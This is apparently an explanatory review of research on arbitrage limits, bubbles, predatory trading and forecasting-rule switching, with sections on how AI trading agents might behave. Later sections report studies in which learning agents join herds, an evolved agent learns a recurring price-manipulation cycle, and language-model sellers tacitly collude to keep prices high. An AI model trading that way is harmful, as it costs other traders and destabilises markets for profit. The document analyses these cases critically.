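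## Can agents who see the error afford to bet against it?

Arbitrage means trading against a mispricing to profit when it closes, and the trader needs money for as long as the mispricing lasts. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of two futures contracts on the same German government bonds, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. For simplicity, they treat the contracts as identical, so the two prices must eventually meet. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will then make DM5,000, whatever happens to the price of the bonds. To hold both contracts, the trader must deposit a total of DM6,500 with the exchanges.

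Suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000. The exchange there immediately demands another DM5,000 to cover the paper loss. A trader who has the cash pays it, waits, and still makes DM5,000. A trader who made the same bet on the same information but doesn't have the cash must close both positions and loses DM5,000.

### When a wrong price gets worse

Noise traders are people who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were real information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) examines the risk that these beliefs become even more mistaken before the traders correct them. It excludes all other risks to isolate this one.

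In their model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time, so its price never moves. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what buyers will pay, although its fundamental value is also $1. The informed traders know this value and how wrong the noise traders are today, but not how wrong the noise traders will be next period, when the informed traders have to sell.

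An informed trader therefore buys an amount equal to

expected gain / (2γ × variance of the next price)

where γ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Even an obvious mispricing attracts only limited purchases. If the noise traders' errors cancel out over time, the second asset's average price is

1 − 2γμ²σ² / (r(1 + r)²)

where r is the dividend, μ is the noise traders' share of the market, and σ is the typical size of their errors. With a dividend of 5 cents, a market that is half noise traders, typical errors of 10 cents and a γ of 1, the price averages about $0.91. The missing 9 cents compensate for a risk that the noise traders create themselves, since the dividend never changes.

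This discount depends on the traders' short horizons. A trader who can hold the asset for many periods collects dividends while waiting and has several chances to sell at a good price. One who never has to sell could push the price to $1. De Long and colleagues suggest that frequent performance reviews can give even long-lived investors a short horizon.

Informed trading always steadies prices in this model, but not by enough. Contrary to Friedman's expectation, noise traders don't necessarily go broke. If they are moderately optimistic, they can earn more on average than the informed traders, because they hold more of an asset that their own unpredictability has made cheap. De Long and colleagues concede that most noise traders might still end up poor, because they also take more risk.

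### When clients leave after a loss

People who can spot a mispricing usually trade with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny assume that clients see only a fund's results and can't judge its strategy, so when the fund loses money, they can't tell whether the manager is incompetent or is right but early. Withdrawing may then be sensible, even though the expected profit on the trade has just risen.

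They represent this with a rule for how much money the fund has in the second round:

F2 = F1 − a D1 (1 − p2/p1)

F1 is the money the fund starts with, D1 is the part it invests, and p1 and p2 are the prices in the two rounds. The expression in brackets is the share of the investment that the fund has lost. The number a describes how clients react to the loss. If a is 0, they make up the loss. If it is 1, they leave the remaining money in the fund, and if it is above 1, they withdraw some of that money too.

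Suppose a fund invests all of its $100 in an asset that will certainly pay $1 per unit. It buys 125 units at $0.80 each. The price then falls to $0.60, so the holding is worth $75. If a is 1, the fund keeps all 125 units and eventually receives $125. If a is 2, clients withdraw $25 and leave the fund with $50. To pay them, it has to sell about 42 units at $0.60, when each dollar invested would earn 67%, compared with 25% at the start.

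That example ignores the effect of the fund's own trades on the price. In Shleifer and Vishny's full model, pessimistic noise traders would push an asset worth $1 down to $0.70 and then, if their mood worsens, to $0.60. Arbitrage funds with 20 cents for each unit of the asset invest everything in the first round and raise that price to $0.90. The model's equations then give these results for the second round:

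| Clients' reaction | Second price | Fall since the first round |
|---|---|---|
| No funds in the market | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| a = 0 | $0.80 | $0.10 |
| a = 1 | $0.77 | $0.13 |
| a = 2 | $0.72 | $0.18 |
| a = 3 | $0.60 | $0.30 |

The funds never push the price below where it would have been without them. But if their clients react strongly, the funds make the fall much larger, because they first hold the price up and then leave. They therefore dampen the disturbance when it is measured by distance from fundamental value, but amplify it when the measure is the size of the drop.

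Managers can anticipate this and hold some money back. With an a of 1.2, they do so if the chance of a worse second round is above 35%. At 50%, they invest about 87% of their money in the first round. This lowers the first price from $0.90 to $0.87 but raises the second from $0.76 to $0.78.

### Three errors that everyone could see

The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split their combined profits 60 to 40 but had separate shares, so Royal Dutch's total market value should have been 1.5 times Shell's. According to *Examples of Dual-listed Companies and Puzzles in their Pricing* (2003), the average gap from this ratio, in either direction, was 9.5% from 1980 to 1995 and 8.5% from 1996 to 2002. In *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (1998), Froot and Dabora found that a share in such a pair tends to rise relative to its twin when the market where it mostly trades rises.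 Of the explanations they tested, which included voting rights, currency movements and taxes, only taxes could explain any of the pattern.

Nobody could convert a Shell share into a Royal Dutch share, so a trader betting on the gap had to wait for the prices to converge, and nothing guaranteed that they would do so by any particular date. Even so, de Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal, in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, calculated that betting on convergence across all such pairs earned abnormal returns of up to almost 10% a year, after trading costs and collateral.

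In March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com. But 3Com closed at $81.81, as if the rest of its business, which was profitable, were worth minus $22 billion. Newspapers pointed this out the next day, yet the anomaly lasted about two months.

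To profit from it, traders had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and buying them back later. Few Palm shares were available to borrow, because 3Com still held most of them and brokers had generally agreed not to lend immediately after the sale. Two weeks later, options prices implied that betting against Palm until November would cost about 29% of its share price. Once Lamont and Thaler counted this cost, which removed the easy profit, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share instead of minus $16.26. Six of the 18 similar share sales they studied produced a clearly negative value for the rest of the parent company.

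Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its partners. One of its bets was that Shell's shares would catch up with Royal Dutch's. The fund began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own capital and some 25 times as much in borrowed money, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets could wipe out its capital. After Russia defaulted in August, frightened investors rushed into the safest assets, and many of the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened at the same time. The fund had lost more than $4 billion by late September, when 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion and took control. They later closed its positions at a small profit.

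LTCM's problem was borrowing, not withdrawals by clients, whose money it had locked in for years. The year before LTCM collapsed, Shleifer and Vishny had warned that lenders could be at least as important as clients in forcing funds to sell, because lenders usually demand repayment as soon as their collateral no longer covers the debt. LTCM had also underestimated how likely its bets were to fail together, so the case doesn't show that a fund with perfect judgement would also have failed.

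### What loosens the limits

These limits should loosen as short selling gets cheaper, investors become more patient and more arbitrageurs enter. The Palm case provides some evidence on short selling. Short sales equalled 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares in the first monthly count, 45% in the second and 148% at their peak in July. (They can exceed 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again.) The implied market value of the rest of 3Com rose over the same period, but it turned positive only when 3Com announced when it would hand over its Palm shares, so less uncertainty about the payoff probably helped too.

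Managers can bet against an error more easily when clients can't withdraw their money quickly, but such money is hard to get. *The Limits of Arbitrage* notes that contracts that stop clients from leaving are uncommon because they also trap clients with bad managers. Closed-end funds, whose investors can sell their shares to someone else but can't withdraw money, held $20 billion of US shares in 1993, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* fits a model to hedge fund data and concludes that lock-ups reduce the problem without eliminating it. In the model, the average new manager gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. The figure falls to 0.80 among those who survive the first year.

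Evidence on the number of arbitrageurs is weaker. Between September 1999 and 2002, the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell averaged 4.7%, about half its earlier level, as we would expect if more money had been bet on the gap closing. But the gap between Unilever's twin shares was still 8.1%, compared with 8.9% in 1980–1995.

Shleifer and Vishny doubt that real markets match the theory in which thousands of small traders together correct a price, each taking a position too small to worry about. They argue that few people have the necessary knowledge. AI could change that by giving many more people that knowledge. However, in their model, all the funds in a market hold the same positions and lose their clients at the same time, so even a thousand funds in the same trade would provide little protection against a run of withdrawals.

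### Which limits would bind an AI trader?

AI should help most where ignorance keeps traders from betting against an error. Besides valuing assets better, an agent might predict noise traders better. It would then face less risk and could take larger positions, although it may prefer to trade ahead of the noise traders. Lamont and Thaler also describe share lending as a slow market in which lenders and borrowers have to find one another, and software could speed up that search.

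AI could also prevent some errors. Palm's price depended on buyers who paid more for its shares than the same shares would have cost through 3Com. A purchasing agent that multiplied Palm's share price by 1.5 and compared the result with 3Com's share price would have bought 3Com instead. If enough buyers had used one, the market would have needed far fewer short sellers to correct the price.

Clients' withdrawals also come partly from ignorance, in this case the client's own. The owner of an AI trader could run copies of it through thousands of simulated markets, which nobody can do with a human manager. An owner who had done this might be more willing to leave money in after a loss, which would lower a. But simulations are least informative about unusual crises, when the owner would most need to rely on them.

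Other limits don't depend on what the agent knows. An exchange will demand the same collateral from an AI trader as from a person, and a budget runs out just as quickly. A loss limit can force more selling than nervous clients would. Suppose an owner's rule closes the whole position after a 20% loss. The fund that bought at $0.80 would start selling at $0.64. If the price is $0.60 by the time it has finished, it has lost 25% and has nothing left invested, the same result as an a of 4.

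The agent might be right that the asset will pay $1, and might explain this clearly to its owner. But the owner set the limit to guard against an agent that is confident and wrong, and may not be able to tell during a crash whether the agent is right. Removing the limit is also dangerous, because an agent that is indifferent to losses and can borrow freely could end up in LTCM's position.

Agents that don't trade in financial markets can face the same problem. Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent works out that a flour shortage is due entirely to panic buying and will end in six weeks. Waiting would make the shortage slightly less severe, but the bakery has only three weeks' worth of flour, so the agent orders more along with everyone else.

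## Does it pay an informed trader to join a bubble?

Some traders who know what an asset is worth have enough money to bet against a bubble but buy into it instead. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, explain why this can make sense. If trend followers will buy after a price rise, it pays to buy before they do, and those early purchases cause the rise that the trend followers respond to.

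### Buying ahead of the trend followers

Arnold and Brunner restate the model date by date. With invented numbers, it works like this:

- **Date 0:** A share costs $100, which is also its fundamental value.
- **Date 1:** Informed traders learn that the share will pay $110 on average instead of $100. Ordinary investors don't know this yet.
- **Date 2:** Ordinary investors learn it too. Trend followers buy half a share for every dollar by which the price rose between dates 0 and 1.
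- **Date 3:** The share makes its payment, which may turn out somewhat above or below $110.

Without informed traders, the price stays at $100 on date 1. The trend followers have no price rise to follow, and on date 2 the price goes to $110, its correct level.

With informed traders, the price rises on date 1, and somebody has to sell to the trend followers on date 2. The sellers go short and will lose money if the payment is unusually high, so they want more than $110. Suppose they sell one share for every dollar above that. The price on date 2 is then

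p2 = 110 + 0.5 × (p1 − 100)

If the informed traders bid the price up only to $110 on date 1, it would reach $115 on date 2. They can foresee this, so they are willing to pay up to $115 on date 1. But that would raise the date 2 price to $117.50, and so on, until the two prices meet at $120. The trend followers buy 10 shares at $120 each, and each share will pay $110 on average.

At that point competition has removed the profit on the early purchases, since the informed traders buy and sell at the same price. They still profit from selling short to the trend followers at $120. If the trend followers bought 0.8 of a share per dollar instead of half a share, the price would reach $150.

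Friedman's proof assumes that speculators' purchases don't affect other people's later demand, but here the purchases on date 1 create the demand on date 2. De Long and colleagues conclude that adding forward-looking speculators can widen price swings around fundamental value.

The result depends on the timing, though. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payment and let the trend followers react only to the latest price change. In the same example, the prices become:

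| Market | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing, no informed traders | $100 | $110 | – | $110 |
| Original timing, with informed traders | $120 | $120 | – | $110 |
| Extra date, no informed traders | $100 | $110 | $115 | $110 |
| Extra date, with informed traders | $110 | $110 | $110 | $110 |

With the extra date, informed traders steady the price. They sell to the trend followers on date 2 and buy the shares back on date 3, before the uncertain payment. Because this trade carries no risk, they don't need a price above $110 to make it. Without them, the trend followers react a date later and push the price to $115.

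If trend followers never forget an old price rise, informed traders mainly make the price rise faster. It reaches $120 at once, whereas without them it would go from $110 to $115 to $117.50 and approach $120 only after enough trading dates. So informed traders can enlarge a bubble, prevent one or make it peak sooner, depending on how long the trend followers keep buying and when the asset's value becomes certain.

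### Waiting for enough others to sell

The informed traders in De Long and colleagues' model know when the trend followers will buy. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) studies informed traders who know that a bubble will burst but not when. They are patient, don't mind risk, and together have enough money to bring the price down. They face none of the limits on arbitrage that stop a fund from waiting out its losses.

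In their model, over-optimistic investors keep an asset's price rising quickly after its fundamental value has stopped growing as fast. Informed traders discover this one after another, and none knows how many found out earlier. The price collapses only when a large enough share of them has sold. An informed trader does best by selling just before the collapse, and misses most of the rise by selling much earlier.

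Suppose that the price outgrows fundamental value by 3% a month once the bubble begins, that the discovery takes 30 months to reach all the informed traders, and that 80% of them must sell to burst the bubble. Until the bubble begins, the chance of it starting is about 1% a month. Each trader then compares the gain from waiting with the loss from waiting too long, and sells when

chance of a crash this month = 3% / share of the price lost in a crash

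The model's equations imply that each trader waits about 10 months after discovering the bubble before selling. The bubble bursts after about 34 months. By then, the price is 2.8 times fundamental value and the chance of a crash has reached about 4.7% a month. The crash cuts the price by 64%.

All the informed traders know about the bubble by month 30, yet it continues for another four months. A trader who finds out in month 30 knows only that the bubble started within the previous 30 months. In month 34, this trader still can't rule out that the bubble is only four months old and that few others have noticed. Levin (2006) explains in his lecture notes *Bubbles and Crashes* that the bubble isn't common knowledge just because everyone knows about it. Common knowledge would also require everyone to know that everyone knows, and so on without end. In this example, it would take until month 60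 for everyone to know that everyone knows.

This is why backward induction doesn't prevent the bubble, even though the bubble can't grow forever. Suppose it would burst by itself in month 54, when a crash would destroy 80% of the price. If traders expected it to last that long, they would sell early enough to burst it in month 47. Expecting that, they would sell early enough to burst it in month 42, then in month 39. But with each step the bubble is smaller when it bursts, so a crash costs less and waiting becomes more attractive. The steps get shorter and stop at month 34. If all traders discovered the bubble at the same moment, and knew they had, the reasoning would continue all the way back and no bubble would form.

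These traders already own the asset and are slow to sell it. They don't push the price up, unlike the early buyers in De Long and colleagues' model. They shorten the bubble by about 20 months compared with a market that has no informed traders, but prolong it by about 10 months compared with one where informed traders sell as soon as they find out about the bubble.

Public news can end such a bubble even if it contains no information about the asset. If every trader who knows about the bubble treats an unexpected event as a signal to sell, the event coordinates their selling. In the example, an event in month 25 would burst the bubble, because more than 80% of the informed traders would know about the bubble by then. An event in month 15 would not, because only half would know. Traders would then learn that the bubble was younger than many had feared, so those who had sold would buy back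 and strengthen it for a while. A sudden price drop can likewise lead to either a crash or a rebound.

However, traders must agree on which events count as signals. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but investors in the late 1990s ignored them and watched the chairman of the Federal Reserve. A date everyone knows in advance has no effect in the model, because traders have already allowed for it.

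Markus Brunnermeier and John Morgan's *Clock Games* (2010) tested the waiting problem in a laboratory. Players received private signals at different times and chose how long to wait before selling. The theory predicts that players will wait less when the signals arrive closer together, and that they will rush to sell after seeing someone else do so. Their behaviour broadly matched both predictions. This supports the account of why people delay, but it offers little evidence about how bubbles grow, because the players' purchases didn't drive the price.

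### Investors who rode real bubbles

Technology shares rose more than fivefold between 1997 and March 2000, then collapsed. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds had invested heavily in these shares during this period. The funds avoided much of the collapse by reducing their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, so it is unlikely that they had simply failed to notice the bubble.

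Brunnermeier and Nagel assume in their study that there was a bubble. In slides for the paper, they cite a calculation that internet share prices implied average earnings growth of about 3,000% over ten years, even if the companies already had the profit margins of established firms.

Riding the bubble was still dangerous. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but stayed too long. He resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. But refusing to join was no safer for a fund manager. The Tiger hedge fund stayed out of technology shares and closed because its returns couldn't keep up.

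Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, looked at a wider range of investors. During the rise, institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did. Hedge funds were the most aggressive institutions, though mutual funds and independent investment advisers put in more money. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions of many kinds sold while individuals bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues see this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which informed traders hold their shares until they sell together.

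It fits De Long and colleagues' model less well, because the trend followers in that model buy after a rise, whereas these individuals bought more as prices fell. They might have been looking for bargains, or reacting slowly to the earlier rise.

The South Sea Company's shares soared and crashed in 1720. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) use records of daily trades at Hoare's Bank, a young London bank, to argue that it knew the shares were overpriced and profited by buying them anyway. They find that neither limits on short selling nor nervous clients constrained the bank, so it chose to ride the bubble when it could have bet against it.

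But we can't tell from one successful bank how often this strategy works. A bank that tried it and lost money might have left no records to study. Isaac Newton also tried to ride the bubble, according to a story that Abreu and Brunnermeier repeat. He sold his shares at a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000.

These studies provide good evidence that investors who know about a bubble don't reliably trade against it, and that some make money by joining it. The evidence that these investors made the bubbles larger is much weaker. The hedge funds' purchases may have attracted trend followers, as De Long and colleagues would predict. But investors who did little more than wait could have the same record of buying during the rise and selling near the top. The funds' sales may even have ended the bubble earlier.

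To tell these apart, researchers would need to estimate how far the funds' purchases moved prices, and how much other investors then bought because of that movement. Profits alone can't distinguish them, because Friedman's stabilising speculators also profit by buying low and selling high.

### Learning agents that join the herd

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, analyses whether agents that learn from their profits would trade with a herd or against it. The model uses an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and uses a formula to set their price from the amounts in the pool. Such programs are common in cryptocurrency trading.

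In each period, news moves the price at random and traders' orders move it further. A herd always buys after a rise and sells after a fall. Profit-seeking agents can trade in the same direction as the last move, trade against it, or stay out. They close each position one period later and pay a fee. Their average profits per unit are

with the herd: λhq − κ

against the herd: −λhq − κ

where h is the size of the herd, λ is the price impact of one unit of orders, q is the chance that the price keeps its direction, and κ is the fee. Trading against the herd therefore always loses money on average. An agent's own effect on the price cancels out over the two trades, so it can profit only from the herd's.

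Joining a bubble pays more when other agents join too, because each one makes the price more likely to keep moving in the same direction. In Aldridge's example, an agent earns 0.185 before the fee if no other profit-seeker joins and 0.211 if half of them do. With a fee of 0.20, joining pays only if more than about 21% have already joined. Aldridge also simulated agents that gradually shift towards whatever pays best. When 15% of them joined at the start, fewer than 1% did by the end, but when 40% joined at the start, the share rose to 98%.

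At full participation, a run of falling prices lasts 3.6 periods on average, compared with 2.6 for the herd alone and 2 if each move's direction were random. Volatility can be a poor measure of this damage. Aldridge proves that a market containing only the herd has the same volatility as one with an equal number of traders who do the opposite. But if a typical news shock is as large as the traders' effect on the price, falls last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

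The damage also depends on agents trading together. In a companion study, Aldridge and colleagues trained agents separately on past cryptocurrency prices, which the agents' trades could not affect. Those rewarded for steady returns seemed to be stabilising. The model implies that the same kind of agent could learn to join a herd if it traded in the same market. Developers who test a trading agent alone could easily miss this behaviour.

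But the model leaves out the conditions that normally make it worthwhile to bet against a bubble. The asset has no fundamental value for the price to return to, and the agents can't hold a position for longer than one period. Aldridge acknowledges that traders could counteract the herd if they could arbitrage against an outside price. So the result doesn't show that learning agents would ride a bubble in an asset whose value they could calculate, although a language model might decide to do so based on what it had read about past bubbles.

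The data don't yet show the effect either. In the companion study's hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, two-hour price changes were about as large as they would be if each hour's change were independent of the last. Aldridge concludes there was no net feedback over that interval.

The agents that trade against the herd in the model are market makers, who earn a spread for taking the other side. In the main example, they shorten the average fall from 2.6 periods to 2. They keep trading only while the spread covers their losses to the trend, so a growing number of riders can drive them out all at once. With a herd of size 0.3, they leave when the riders' capital passes 0.51 and don't return until it drops below 0.21.

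## Does it pay to worsen another agent's trouble?

Investors who ride a bubble profit from people who choose to trade, but investors can also profit from traders whose lenders, clients or loss limits force them to sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows that rivals who know about such a sale can profit by selling too and buying back after the price has dropped. Business Week alleged that some of LTCM's trading partners did this to the hedge fund in 1998.

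### Selling alongside a forced seller

Suppose a share costs $100, and each unit sold lowers the price by $1 while each unit bought raises it by $1. One trader has to sell 10 units. A rival who knows this sells five units first and buys them back last:

| Step | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rival sells 5 | $100 to $95 | rival receives $487.50 |
| Forced seller sells 10 | $95 to $85 | forced seller receives $900 |
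| Rival buys 5 | $85 to $90 | rival pays $437.50 |

The rival makes $50. Without the rival, the price would have fallen from $100 to $90 and the forced seller would have received $950, so the rival's gain equals the forced seller's loss. The price ends at $90 either way, but the rival makes it dip to $85 first.

The rival can profit without selling first. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, both traders can sell equally fast, so they sell at the same time. In the example, if the rival sells 10 units alongside the forced seller, the price falls to $80 and the rival again makes $50. Selling is worthwhile even at $81, below the $90 where the price will settle, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down.

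The rival buys as much as it sells, so its own effect on the price cancels out. All of its profit comes from the forced seller's effect. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predatory trading from manipulation, in which traders profit from price changes they cause themselves.

A predator can also create the trouble it exploits. If an owner's rule is to sell its 10 units once the price falls to $95, the rival's first five sales trigger that sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that predators can push an otherwise solvent trader into distress, and that the resulting price fall can push others into distress too. Any agent that infers an AI trader's loss limit will know when that trader has to sell.

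According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, the same traders steady prices most of the time but destabilise them in a crisis. A developer who tested an agent that behaved this way only in calm markets would conclude that it was stabilising.

### When rivals hold back or buy

A lone predator can wait until the forced seller has finished before buying back. Several predators can't, because each wants to buy before the others push the price up. The table applies Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas to a market where the price starts at $116 and the large traders, including the forced sellers, hold 16 shares between them and have room for 20:

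| Predators | Forced sellers | Lowest price | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100.00 | $110.00 |
| 2 | 1 | $110.00 | $113.33 |
| 6 | 3 | $112.50 | $113.33 |
| 18 | 9 | $113.08 | $113.33 |

Rivals don't sell if they have enough room to buy. With two rivals and one forced seller, the rivals start buying immediately if each trader initially holds less than half of its maximum position.

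*Episodic Liquidity Crises*, by Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, finds that more traders make the problem worse, probably because the predators in its model must finish with as many shares as they started with and so can't permanently absorb any of the forced sale. Selling quickly also lowers the price temporarily, on top of the lasting effect. If this temporary effect is small, a single predator in the $100 market makes about $17 and costs the forced seller about $33. The rest goes to outside investors, who buy cheaply during the rush. With nine predators, the ten traders lose about $41 in total, and the forced seller loses at least that much.

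In Carlin and colleagues' two-trader model, the predator makes the price fall sooner but no lower. Its later purchases only absorb some of the forced seller's later sales. Predation can therefore be expensive for the victim without making the crash deeper.

Because predators gain less than their victims lose, two traders who each expect to at times be in trouble can both do better by leaving each other alone, if they care enough about the future. Under the same conditions, if each trader is forced to sell in half of all rounds, both must value the next round at 57% or more of the current one. If each is forced to sell in only one round out of ten, the minimum is 90%.

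This truce also requires both traders to benefit from it. When forced sales are rare, the safer trader must be at least half as likely to get into trouble as the other, and in some markets at least four-fifths as likely. A well-funded AI trader among weaker rivals would have little reason to avoid worsening their trouble.

Even traders who normally avoid exploiting one another will do so when the stakes are high enough, so a market can look easy to trade in until someone has to make an unusually large sale. Carlin and colleagues quote a New York Times report that Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes in August 2004. Rivals said it bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later and had broken an unspoken agreement.

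*Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schoeneborn and Schied, 2007) finds that rivals who have more time than the seller may go beyond holding back and help, by buying during the forced sale and reselling later. Whether they do depends on how many rivals there are, how long they can wait and how the price responds to trades.

For example, suppose a hurried sale immediately drops the price from $100 to $87 and slowly pushes it to $85, after which it recovers to $98. A rival who joins the selling makes at most $2 a unit, while one who buys and waits makes at least $11. But if the price first drops to $98, slides to $85 and recovers only to $87, joining the selling can earn up to $13 and buying earns at most $2. Predatory selling is therefore more profitable than buying when the price impact is mostly lasting, and less profitable when it is mostly temporary. *A state-constrained differential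 game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation* (2013) adds that rivals may buy even if they face the same deadline as the seller, provided the deadline is far enough away.

### Sales that everyone can see coming

On Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, traders can have a large order carried out in small pieces, one every 30 seconds. Everyone can see the full order's size, direction and duration from the start. If advance knowledge reliably attracted predatory traders, these orders should be expensive.

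*Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million large trades that their owners had split up privately. After allowing for differences such as size and pace, it found that the announced orders moved the price about 0.09 percentage points less. Other traders also offered to trade more on the opposite side, especially when the announced order was large. The paper cites similar evidence from crude-oil funds, which replace their expiring contracts on a predictable schedule. Other traders mainly supplied liquidity to these funds instead of preying on them.

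This is good evidence that knowing about a trade in advance isn't enough to make predation profitable, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies. Traders on Hyperliquid choose whether to announce an order, and those who do usually trade slowly. Their typical order makes up about 0.45% of trading while it runs, compared with 3.4% for the hidden trades. Someone who has to meet a lender's demand by the end of the day can't trade that slowly.

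Exchange rules can remove some of the predator's profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at one price. If the 15 units in the first example were sold in one batch, each would sell for $85, and the rival would lose $25 by buying five units back at $90.

But this rule wouldn't help the forced seller. Even without a rival, all 10 units would sell at $90, for $900 in total, the same as under predation. The rival's $50 would go to the buyers instead. A sale too large for one batch would also give the rival another opportunity.

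### An agent that learned to manipulate a market

These models give traders the information they need about each other. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) examined what an agent would learn by itself. The study simulated 20,000 small investors, 70% of whom were more likely to buy if the price had risen over the past five days. The rest traded at random. A small neural network controlled one large trader. Its inputs included the recent price change, the trader's holdings and how far the price was from fundamental value.

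An evolutionary procedure created 40 versions of the network at a time, ran them through 2,000 trading days, and based the next 40 on the most successful ones. After 800 generations, the agent had developed a repeating cycle:

1. It buys for about 26 days.
2. It pushes the price up for about 38 days by buying and selling at the same time.
3. It sells gradually for about 130 days.
4. It waits about 28 days while the price returns towards fundamental value.

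The agent completed 8 to 11 cycles in each test run. Over about eight years of trading, its total return averaged 37.7%, or roughly 4% a year, and its best was 51%. Simple rules that followed the trend or traded against it lost money on average.

How price impact scales with order size determines whether small swings grow. In this market, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, so small orders have a large effect for their size. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified equations, the agent's reactions therefore enlarge small swings. As the swings grow, each extra unit traded moves the price less, so the swings level off at a steady size. If price impact is instead proportional to order size, the pull towards fundamental value is too strong for small swings to grow, and there is no lasting cycle.

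However, Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about whether proportional impact always keeps a market of only the small investors stable. They write in their abstract that it does, but in their analysis they find that moderate herding makes such a market unstable. Their claim that the square-root shape is necessary for manipulation needs a clearer test, such as training new agents under both kinds of impact.

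The agent also had some help, though none of it seems to have been essential. In the simulation, it could raise the price by trading with itself, and small investors reacted half as strongly while it was selling. The training reward apparently included a bonus for completing cycles. The trained agent earned about as much when Zhou and colleagues removed either of the first two advantages, and a new agent trained without the bonus still completed six to 11 cycles.

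A more important limitation is that only one trader learned. The small investors followed the same formula after every cycle, and no other large trader competed with the agent, which started with capital equal to 25% of the value of all tradable shares. People who lost money in several cycles might stop following the price. A second learner could trade against a pattern that repeated about every 222 days, especially because the first agent made price changes slightly easier to predict.

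The agent also did not learn predatory trading as Brunnermeier and Pedersen define it, because nobody had to sell. In the simplified equations, the cycle continues even without the small investors' herding. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate prices if the market allows it and nobody else adapts.

Manipulators can also mislead traders who read the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell. In spoofing, they place orders they don't intend to carry out, so that others misjudge demand. Zhou and colleagues say the closest precedent for their method is a 2021 simulation of spoofing by Wang, Hoang and co-authors. But Wang and co-authors programmed the manipulation rule, so their simulation doesn't show that an agent would discover spoofing on its own.

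### Collusion without a crash

Learning agents might also find ways to cooperate at other traders' expense. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, two predators who coordinated could act as one and wait for the forced seller to finish selling. In the market with two predators and one forced seller, the price would then fall to $100 instead of $110.

Predators could keep this up without an explicit agreement only if they could see each other's trades, so that they could punish anyone who bought early. On Hyperliquid, anyone can trace trades to an account. This openness seems to help traders who announce their orders, but it could also help predators collude.

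Collusion can also keep prices steady. Carlin and colleagues describe large traders who leave each other alone and charge outsiders to handle their sales. In the $100 market, an outsider with 10 units to sell would pay up to about $33 to avoid predation. These traders could earn a steady income from a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, without causing a crash. The language-model sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments similarly kept prices steady but above the competitive level.

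Colluding agents of this kind would count as stabilising if we judged them only by how much prices move. Researchers who test trading agents should therefore also measure how much it costs everyone else to trade with them.

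## When agents switch between forecasting rules, do prices settle?

The small investors in Zhou and colleagues' simulation kept chasing the price no matter how much they lost, but people tend to drop a method that loses money. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models a market where everyone can switch methods. Agents choose among a few ways of forecasting the price, and more of them choose whichever has worked best lately. The price often doesn't settle, even though the bad methods lose followers.

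### How calm undoes itself

Hommes and Brock's main example is a farm market. Farmers decide how much to grow one period before they sell, so they must forecast the price. They can assume for free that the last price will hold, or pay a cost C for a perfect forecast. After each harvest they compare the profits of the two methods, and a number β measures how readily they switch to the more profitable one. If β is 0, they ignore profits and split evenly between the methods, while if it is very high, nearly all of them take whichever method earned more last time.

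When the price is at rest, both methods give the same forecast, so paying for one is a waste. The share of farmers who use the free method is then

1 / (1 + exp(−βC))

With a β of 5 and a C of 1, that is 99.3%.

Now suppose that farmers grow 1.35 more units for every extra dollar they expect to receive, while buyers want one unit less for every extra dollar they have to pay. If a share n of the farmers is naive, a gap x between the price and its resting level develops as

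x(t+1) = −[1.35n / (1 + 1.35(1 − n))] x(t)

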